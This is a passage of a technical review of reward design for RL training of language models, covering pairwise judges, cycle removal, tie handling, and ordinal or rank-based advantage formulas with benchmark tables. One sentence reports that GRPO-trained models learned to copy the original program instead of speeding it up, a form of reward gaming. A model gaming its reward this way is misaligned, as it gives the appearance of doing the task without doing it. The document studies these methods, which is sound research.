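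Fixed references make rewards comparable over time. In ArenaRL, by contrast, every group's average reward is 0.5, however good the policy becomes. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), which runs tournaments for long-form writing, has a similar problem because the opponents keep changing, so it relies on outside tests to measure progress. But fixed references can bring ties back. Five references allow only six rewards, much like a six-point scale with an example answer marking each boundary between points. Once the policy beats all five references, every answer gets the top reward.

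Showing the judge the whole group in one call is the option that takes the least compute. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, trained a judge that reads a written principle, such as a preference for concise answers, and returns its reasoning, a score for every answer and a ranking. Training penalized the judge more for confusing two answers of very different quality than for confusing two similar ones. It also gave the judge a small reward for keeping its scores consistent with its ranking and following the required format. The paper reports state-of-the-art results on an existing benchmark for reward models, and improvements in safety and helpfulness when the judge was used to train a policy. All the answers have to fit in the single call, which could be difficult with long agent records.

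Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, compared several of these approaches using one judge, Qwen3-32B. They trained Qwen3-14B with GRPO on 1,000 user requests and repeated each run five times. The last row shows their own method, which removes contradictory comparisons.

| Reward | Arena-Hard | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 49.1 | 7.95 |
| Separate 1–10 ratings | 48.4 | 8.12 |
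| Ranking in one call | 49.4 | 8.24 |
| Win rates over all pairs | 51.6 | 8.44 |
| All pairs, with contradictions removed | 52.9 | 8.56 |

This is better evidence for comparisons than ArenaRL's main results, because the judge, training data and policy were the same. The one-call ranking came from an ordinary prompted judge, so it doesn't show how well a judge trained to rank answers would do.

Two details weaken the result. The comparison prompt had much more detailed instructions than the rating prompt, although win rates also did well with a short comparison prompt (51.2 on Arena-Hard). Separate ratings also scored higher than win rates on the first turn of MT-Bench, at 7.93 against 7.58.

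### Contradictory comparisons

A judge can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Liu and colleagues measured how often such cycles occur in sets of four answers from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. At least one cycle appeared in 5.0 percent of sets with GPT-5.2 as the judge and 8.2 percent with DeepSeek-V3.2.

Cycles are probably more common in GRPO groups than in RewardBench 2 sets. Each RewardBench 2 set contains one good answer and three worse ones, while answers from one policy can be very similar. Cycles are also more likely in larger groups. If a judge picked the winner of each pair at random, 62.5 percent of sets of four would contain a cycle, compared with 99.98 percent of groups of eight. In simulations with eight to twelve answers, Liu and colleagues found cycles in 95 percent of groups even when each verdict had a 90 percent chance of being right.

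The effect of a cycle depends on the method. With win rates, A, B and C each beat one of the other two, so the contradiction becomes a tie. In a knockout tournament, the winner depends on which pair meets first. If A meets B first, A goes through and loses to C, but if B meets C first, B goes through and loses to A.

Liu and colleagues treat a cycle as a sign that at least one verdict is wrong. The judge compares all pairs, and the program draws an arrow from the winner of each pair to the loser. It then orders the answers by moving unbeaten ones to the front and those without a win to the back. If neither kind is left, it picks the answer with the most wins minus losses. The program then deletes any arrow that points against the final order, and each answer's reward is its wins minus losses among the remaining arrows.

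In the paper's example, five answers have the true order A, B, C, D, E, but the judge wrongly prefers E to B. As a result, B and C tie on win rate, as do D and E. Removing that verdict restores the full order, because the other nine are correct.

The remedy does not always identify the wrong verdict. Suppose A, B and C form a cycle and all three beat D. Deleting any one of the cycle's three arrows resolves the contradiction, so the order depends on which answer the program happens to pick first. Win rates would give A, B and C the same advantage, +0.58. After the deletion, they get +1.07, +0.53 and 0, although the judge's verdicts provide no basis for ranking the three.

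Training with the method gave a score 1.3 points higher on Arena-Hard than training with plain win rates, and the score was higher with each of four judge prompts. Breaking cycles by deleting random arrows gave no gain (51.6, the same as win rates), which suggests that the improvement depends on which arrows are deleted. But repeated runs of the same method typically differed by about a point, and the gain was only 0.6 points with a smaller policy and a different training algorithm.

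Removing cycles also does not correct consistent errors. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer answer produces no cycles to remove.

### Eight equally good answers

The main objection to ranking is that it orders answers even when they don't differ in quality. If eight answers are equally good, ArenaRL still ranks them from first to eighth and gives them advantages from +1.53 to −1.53, the same as it would if the best answer were excellent and the worst useless.

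Raising the constant ε in GRPO's formula can dampen very small differences in expected scores, but it doesn't help with rank rewards. Rank rewards in a group of eight always have a standard deviation of 0.33, so a larger ε shrinks the advantages equally in every group, whether or not the ranking is meaningful.

How much harm this does depends on why the judge picks one answer over another. If its choices are random, their effects cancel out over many groups and only slow training. A judge whose errors are random can still be useful if it picks the better answer slightly more often than chance. Suppose a judge is right about 55 percent of close pairs. Over 100 pairs, correct verdicts outnumber wrong ones by about 10 on average, with a standard deviation of about 10. Over 10,000 pairs, the average margin is about 1,000 and the standard deviation about 100.

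If the choices share a bias, more data makes the problem worse. A slight preference for long answers may be too weak to turn an 8 into a 9, but it can decide every comparison between equally good answers. The longest answer would then get +1.53 and the shortest −1.53 in group after group. Whole-number ratings hide small biases like this one, along with small differences in quality.

This matters most when a system compares answers only after their rewards tie. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) does this for maths and code problems when the automatic rewards in a group are all the same. If a judge gives 90 percent of answers a rating of 8, 43 percent of groups of eight answers would tie. Rating every answer first and running ArenaRL's tournament only on the tied groups would then take about 20 calls per group on average, compared with 28 for running the tournament on every group.

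A tie between automatic rewards is weak evidence that the answers are equally good. Eight correct solutions may earn the same reward with very different reasoning, which a comparison can assess. Holistic ratings already reflect overall quality, so answers that tie on them are more likely to be close in quality.

### When to keep a tie

A judge should declare a tie when two answers are equally good or when it cannot reliably distinguish the better one. In both cases, there is no reliable reason to train the model to favor one answer over the other.

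The judge's prompt can allow for this. Liu and colleagues tested two nearly identical comparison prompts. One told the judge to find a winner whenever possible, and the other told it to choose a tie whenever it was in doubt. The cautious prompt reduced the share of sets with cycles from 5.7 to 2.3 percent. Its measured accuracy was lower, at 76.8 percent against 82.0, but it produced better policies:

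| How the comparisons became rewards | Arena-Hard, decisive prompt | Arena-Hard, cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Win rates | 50.2 | 51.6 |
| Elo ratings (as in chess) | 50.6 | 52.0 |
| Contradictions removed | 51.4 | 52.4 |

The differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but all three favour the cautious prompt. A judge that finds more winners therefore does not necessarily give better rewards.

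Comparing each pair in both orders also helps find doubtful verdicts. If the judge always picks the first answer, the two verdicts disagree every time and the pair becomes a tie. If it picks at random, they disagree only half the time, so the check misses many random verdicts. When the judge gives scores or probabilities, the system can also require a minimum gap before it declares a winner, as *TrustJudge* does with its tolerance.

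The reward formula then has to preserve the ties. ArenaRL's formula breaks them by giving every answer a different rank. Scoring each answer by its wins minus its losses preserves them, so if all 28 comparisons in a group of eight are ties, every advantage is zero. But if the judge accidentally picks a winner in just one of those comparisons, the winner gets a reward of +1, the loser gets −1 and the other six answers get 0. GRPO divides these rewards by their standard deviation, which produces advantages of +2, −2 and 0.

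Leaving out the division would limit the damage, because the accidental verdict would produce advantages of only +1 and −1, while a group in which the judge found a clear order would have advantages from +7 to −7.

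## Advantages computed from order and grade thresholds

Comparing answers produces new verdicts but requires extra judge calls. Another approach avoids those calls by keeping the existing ratings and changing only the formula that turns them into advantages.

GRPO's formula gives the step from 7 to 8 the same value as the step from 2 to 3, but nothing in a judge's instructions guarantees that the two are equal. Under the prompt Patel and colleagues used, an answer that breaks any requirement gets the lowest rating, so the step from 1 to 2 can separate an unsafe answer from a safe one, while the step from 7 to 8 may reflect a slightly better tone. Such a scale is ordinal, meaning that a higher rating indicates a better answer but not how much better it is.

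### Splitting a rating into thresholds

Patel and colleagues' method, ODRPO (Ordinal Decomposition for Robust Policy Optimization), treats a rating as the result of several pass-or-fail tests. On a ten-point scale, an answer rated 8 passes thresholds 1 to 8 and fails thresholds 9 and 10. For each threshold k, the program gives an answer a 1 for a pass and a 0 for a fail, and normalizes these values within the group:

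**A_i^(k) = (pass_i^(k) − μ_k) / √(μ_k(1 − μ_k))**

Here μ_k is the share of the group that passes, and the square root is the standard deviation of the ones and zeros. The answer's advantage is a weighted sum over the thresholds:

**A_i = w_1 × A_i^(1) + … + w_K × A_i^(K)**

A threshold contributes to the advantages only if some answers in the group pass it and others fail. With all weights equal to 1, a group of seven 8s and one 7 has one such threshold and gets the same advantages as under GRPO, +0.38 for each 8 and −2.65 for the 7. A group of seven 10s and one 1 has nine such thresholds, so its advantages are nine times as large, whereas GRPO would give both groups the same advantages.

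ODRPO therefore partly keeps the assumption of equal steps, because a nine-point gap still counts as nine thresholds. But the value of each step now also depends on how many answers fall on either side of it.

Patel and colleagues mainly tested two sets of weights. The first, Gini weighting, is:

**w_k = √k × (0.1 + 4μ_k(1 − μ_k))**

The term 4μ_k(1 − μ_k) is 1 when half of the group passes and approaches 0 when nearly all or nearly none do. The factor √k gives higher thresholds more weight. The second, Gini-Median weighting, also reduces the weight of thresholds below the group's median rating M by multiplying that term by e^(−(M − k)/2).

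### One low rating in a group of eight

Suppose a judge rates eight answers 8, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9, 9 and 3. Thresholds 4 to 8 separate the 3 from the other seven answers, and threshold 9 separates the 9s from the rest. The other thresholds are inactive.

At each of thresholds 4 to 8, the seven answers that pass get +0.38 and the 3 gets −2.65. At threshold 9, the 9s get +1.29 and the other answers get −0.77. Without weights, the totals are:

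- **each 9:** 5 × 0.38 + 1.29 ≈ +3.18
- **each 8:** 5 × 0.38 − 0.77 ≈ +1.12
- **the 3:** 5 × (−2.65) − 0.77 ≈ −14.0

The last column of the table divides the gap between a 9 and an 8 by the gap between an 8 and the 3.

| Formula | Each 9 | Each 8 | The 3 | Ratio of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +0.67 | +0.13 | −2.56 | 0.20 |
| Thresholds, no weights | +3.18 | +1.12 | −14.0 | 0.14 |
| Thresholds, Gini weights | +6.49 | +0.06 | −19.7 | 0.33 |
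| Thresholds, Gini-Median weights | +5.49 | −0.94 | −12.7 | 0.55 |

Under GRPO, the ratio is one point divided by five, or 0.2. Splitting the rating into thresholds lowers it to 0.14, because a 7–1 split has a smaller standard deviation than a 5–3 split, and dividing by a smaller number enlarges the gap. Splitting alone therefore gives the low rating more influence relative to the difference between good answers. The Gini weights reverse this by favouring more even splits and higher thresholds, so differences at the top of the scale count for more.

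### Does the method resist outliers?

Patel and colleagues argue that thresholds prevent one noisy rating from corrupting the whole group's update. In the example, suppose the 3 was an accident and the answer deserved an 8. With the correct rating, GRPO would give the 9s an advantage of +1.29 and the 8s −0.77, a gap of 2.07. The accidental 3 shrinks that gap to 0.54 and makes the 8s' advantage positive.

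With unweighted thresholds, the gap between the 9s and the 8s stays at 2.07 because an 8 and a 3 both fail threshold 9, so the claim is correct in this respect. The Gini weights also preserve the gap, since the weight of threshold 9 doesn't change.

But the misrated answer itself can be penalized much more heavily than under GRPO. In a group of eight, GRPO never gives an advantage larger than 2.65 in either direction, while ODRPO's sum can reach −14 or lower. Patel and colleagues then normalize the advantages over the whole batch, which limits the penalty but also affects the other groups. Suppose a batch has 64 groups, and the 63 without the misrated answer each contain five 8s and three 9s. After division by the batch's standard deviation, the accidental 3 gets an advantage of −11.7 without weights, −6.1 with Gini weights and −4.0 with Gini-Median weights, compared with −2.6 under GRPO.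 The division also shrinks the advantages in the other 63 groups by 17 percent without weights and by 4 percent with Gini weights.

The weights also protect much better against ratings that are too low than against ratings that are too high. In a group rated 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3 and 8, GRPO makes the advantage gap between a 3 and a 2 0.20 times the gap between the 8 and a 3. Either set of weights lowers this ratio slightly, to 0.19, because √k gives more weight to the high thresholds that only the 8 passes, and the median term reduces the weights only of thresholds below the median. A judge that alternates between very low and very high ratings for the same answer will make both kinds of mistake.

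*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) puts even more weight on rare high scores. Its method, TailRL, divides one unit of credit per threshold equally among the answers that pass it. In the group with the accidental 3, the ratio is 0.47, so the difference between the 9s and the 8s matters more than under GRPO. In the group with a single 8, the ratio is only 0.04, and that answer dominates the update.

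This makes sense when a rare high score is reliable. In one of their experiments, models rewrote slow programs and were rewarded for a correct rewrite by how much faster it ran. Models trained with GRPO learned to copy the original program and earned an average reward just below 1, while those trained with TailRL reached 2.92. A measured speed-up is real even if it is rare, but when a judge gives only one 10 in a group, it may have misread that response. All four of their tasks used automatic rewards.

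Another way to limit outliers is to change the baseline. *MC-GRPO* (2026) subtracts the group's median instead of its mean. In the group with the accidental 3, this moves the baseline from 7.75 to 8, but the ratio stays at 0.20 because every answer shifts by the same amount. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) reports that moving one reward by 16 standard deviations shifted the group mean by one standard deviation, but shifted a more robust centre by only 0.06 standard deviations. The outlier still inflated the scale and so shrank the differences between the other answers' advantages. When one reward moved by four standard deviations, these differences fell to 15 percent of their original size under standard normalization, but only to 53 percent when the method also limited the outlier's effect on the scale.

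### ODRPO's benchmark results

Patel and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B for one pass through UltraFeedback, using the same 1–10 judge as in their noise measurements. They compared ODRPO with GRPO and with MaxRL, which divides by the mean reward. ODRPO can use either method's divisor at each threshold.

They evaluated the policies on three benchmarks. FACTS checks whether answers are faithful to a supplied document, AlpacaEval measures the win rate against the untrained policy, and IFEval checks whether answers follow explicit instructions, such as a word limit. All scores are percentages, and the last column gives the relative change in the mean.

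| Policy and division | Formula | FACTS | AlpacaEval | IFEval | Mean | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | Standard | 19.0 | 56.9 | 64.8 | 46.9 | – |
| | No weights | 19.3 | 59.3 | 64.7 | 47.8 | +1.9% |
| | Gini | 20.1 | 57.1 | 65.3 | 47.5 | +1.2% |
| | Gini-Median | 20.0 | 58.1 | 66.1 | 48.1 | +2.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MaxRL | Standard | 14.2 | 53.2 | 66.1 | 44.5 | – |
| | Gini | 16.0 | 56.9 | 64.5 | 45.8 | +2.9% |
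| | Gini-Median | 16.3 | 57.2 | 64.4 | 46.0 | +3.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | Standard | 12.2 | 55.3 | 65.2 | 44.2 | – |
| | Gini | 13.0 | 56.6 | 64.7 | 44.8 | +1.3% |
| | Gini-Median | 13.0 | 56.4 | 65.2 | 44.9 | +1.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, MaxRL | Standard | 11.7 | 55.3 | 64.3 | 43.8 | – |
| | Gini | 12.7 | 56.3 | 65.4 | 44.8 | +2.4% |
| | Gini-Median | 13.3 | 56.0 | 66.4 | 45.2 | +3.3% |

The weighted versions beat their baselines on FACTS and AlpacaEval in every case but had mixed results on IFEval. The largest gains on a single benchmark were 14.8 percent (2.1 points) on FACTS and 7.5 percent (4.0 points) on AlpacaEval, both with Qwen2.5-7B and MaxRL. The method added no measurable training time.

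The results do not show that the weights are responsible. The unweighted version gives outliers the most influence, yet it had the highest AlpacaEval score in the table and a better mean than Gini weighting. Most of the differences are also small. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 50 percent has a standard error of almost two points, and the table does not show how much results vary between training runs. The GRPO baseline's reward also dropped suddenly partway through training, which did not happen in the ODRPO runs. ODRPO may be more stable, or the baseline may have had one unlucky run.

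Patel and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for thresholds. They prove that with three or more grades, GRPO's average update is not the gradient of any single objective. Normalizing each threshold separately gives the update such an objective, which in large groups is proportional to the sum of arcsin(√P_k) over the thresholds, where P_k is the policy's chance of getting a rating of at least k. They note that Gini-Median weighting and batch normalization each break this guarantee. Since they used batch normalization in training, the proof doesn't explain their results.

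### Evenly spaced ranks

*GOPO* (the name stands for Group Ordinal Policy Optimization) discards the size of the gaps entirely. It sorts the answers by reward and spaces their advantages evenly from +2 for the best to −2 for the worst:

**A_i = 2 − (rank_i − 1) × 4 / (G − 1)**

In a group of eight answers, the advantages from best to worst are +2, +1.43, +0.86, +0.29, −0.29, −0.86, −1.43 and −2, whatever the rewards were. The argument for ignoring the size of the reward gaps is that developers usually train reward models on pairs of answers, so the models learn which answer is better but not by how much. A prompted judge isn't trained this way, but the size of the gaps between its scores may be just as unreliable.

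The paper tested GOPO with Qwen3 models of three sizes on summarization and chat, using rewards from trained reward models. GPT-5 then compared answers from policies trained with GOPO and GRPO for the same number of steps. The table gives GOPO's win rate at the last checkpoint, averaged over three sampling temperatures:

| Policy | Summaries | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 56% | 52% |
| Qwen3-4B | 51% | 54% |
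| Qwen3-8B | 56% | 57% |

GOPO also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps. Some of this speed may come from larger updates rather than from ranking. The paper proves, under simplifying assumptions, that the mean squared size of the random part of the update is 4(G + 1) / (3(G − 1)) times as large in GOPO as in GRPO. For groups of eight this ratio is 1.71, so the random part is about 31 percent larger. The increase comes from using +2 and −2 as endpoints. The advantages ArenaRL computes from tournament ranks are also evenly spaced, but they run only from +1.53 to −1.53. A GRPO run with every advantage multiplied by 1.31 would help separate the effect of larger updates from the effect of ranking.

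Reward models produce decimals that rarely tie, and GOPO's formula assigns every answer a different rank. Whole-number ratings need a rule for ties. Tied answers can share the average of the ranks they occupy, or the program can put them in an arbitrary order. The choice makes a large difference in the group with the accidental 3:

| Rating | GRPO | GOPO, shared ranks | GOPO, arbitrary ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
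| 9 (three answers) | +0.67 each | +1.43 each | +2, +1.43, +0.86 |
| 8 (four answers) | +0.13 each | −0.57 each | +0.29, −0.29, −0.86, −1.43 |
| 3 (one answer) | −2.56 | −2 | −2 |

With arbitrary ranks, the advantages of the first and last answers rated 8 differ by 1.71, three times the difference between the lowest-ranked 9 and the highest-ranked 8. If all eight answers tied, arbitrary ranks would still spread their advantages from +2 to −2, while shared ranks would give every answer zero. An order that seems arbitrary can also be biased. For example, if the program lists answers in the order they finish and breaks ties by position, shorter answers will tend to rank higher.

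Shared ranks are the safer choice, and some systems already use them. In *JoyInside-VLM-Agent* (2026), several judges rank a whole group of answers and may declare ties, and tied answers share the mean of their ranks. *Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) converts ranks to the corresponding points on a normal distribution and averages these values for tied answers. With this method, the 9s in the same group get +0.97, the 8s get −0.34 and the 3 gets −1.53, which is the largest negative advantage possible in a group of eight. The paper's full method did best on most of its benchmarks, but it also changes how much credit each token gets, and the tasks had checkable answers.

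With shared ranks, the gap between a 9 and an 8 is 1.4 times the gap between an 8 and the 3. This is an improvement if the 3 is an accident, but a problem if that answer contains dangerous advice, because ranking removes the information that the judge scored it far below the others.

### A minimum acceptable score

Ranks and group means both leave the least bad answers in a bad group with positive advantages. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, a revised version of Garg and Venkatesh's paper, prevent this by setting a lower limit on the baseline:

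**baseline = the larger of the group mean and the minimum acceptable score**

**advantage = reward − baseline**

In the CoRPO paper's example, the group's mean reward is −1.125 and a failed answer has a reward of −1. GRPO uses the group mean as its baseline, so the failed answer gets an advantage of +0.125 and training makes it more likely. CoRPO sets a minimum baseline of 0, so the same answer gets an advantage of −1. Once the group mean rises above that minimum, CoRPO uses the same baseline as GRPO. Under GRPO, failures with a positive advantage made up 18 percent of the early batch examined in the paper.

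The policy in their experiments was itself a judge. Qwen3-8B read a coding or maths problem with one correct and one incorrect solution, and rated each solution −2, −1, 1 or 2. The reward depended on whether the correct solution got the higher rating, and by how much. The table gives the average accuracy over 16 attempts per problem:

| Training problems | Test problems | GRPO | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
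| Coding | Coding | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| Coding | Maths | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| Maths | Maths | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| Maths | Coding | 47.0% | 47.2% |

CoRPO did slightly worse on the kind of problem it trained on and slightly better on the other kind. Garg and colleagues attribute this to more cautious updates that rely mainly on discouraging failures early in training. The test sets contained only 196 coding and 157 maths problems, so the differences are weak evidence.

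The method is harder to apply to holistic ratings. In the experiments, a program checked whether each solution was correct, so zero was a natural dividing line. Garg and colleagues say that their guarantee is meaningful only when correctness is objective. For advice or a short story, someone has to decide whether a 5, a 6 or a 7 is acceptable, and the right cut-off may differ between prompts. A judge's general leniency, which GRPO cancels out, also matters again because it can lift unacceptable answers above the cut-off.

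Many judges' ratings would rarely trigger the minimum. If most ratings fall between 7 and 9 and the minimum is 6, nearly every group has a mean above it, and CoRPO behaves like GRPO. With that minimum, CoRPO gives every answer in a group tied at 3 an advantage of −3, so training discourages all of them, while every answer in a group tied at 8 gets an advantage of zero.

### Equal scores stay equal

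None of these formulas can identify the better of two answers that both got an 8. ODRPO gives them the same advantage because they pass the same thresholds, and CoRPO does so because it subtracts the same baseline from both. GOPO also gives them the same advantage if tied answers share a rank. If it ranks tied answers arbitrarily, the better one gets the higher advantage only by chance. The formulas can still help when GRPO gives too much or too little weight to a real difference, because they change the spacing between grades.

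The formulas can use finer scores if the judge provides them. Patel and colleagues extend ODRPO to decimal scores by placing a threshold at every possible value, so it can also use expected scores. The formulas treat very small gaps differently. For eight answers with expected scores from 8.01 to 8.08, GOPO still spreads the advantages from +2 to −2. Unweighted thresholds keep them between about −0.08 and +0.08 before batch normalization, which is safer if the differences are noise.

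Using more ratings per answer can also improve results with a threshold formula. When Patel and colleagues used MaxRL's division and Gini-Median weights, the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 57.2 percent with one rating per answer to 59.8 percent with a majority vote over 32 ratings.

Asking a judge to rank outputs instead of scoring them can distinguish even more of them. Yu's Gemini judge tied half of the pairs when it scored moon landings but only 2.7 percent when it ranked them. Its rankings were also more accurate than its scores. It was 1.4 percentage points more accurate than a weaker Gemini model at ranking but 1.8 points less accurate at scoring, because so many of its scores were the same.
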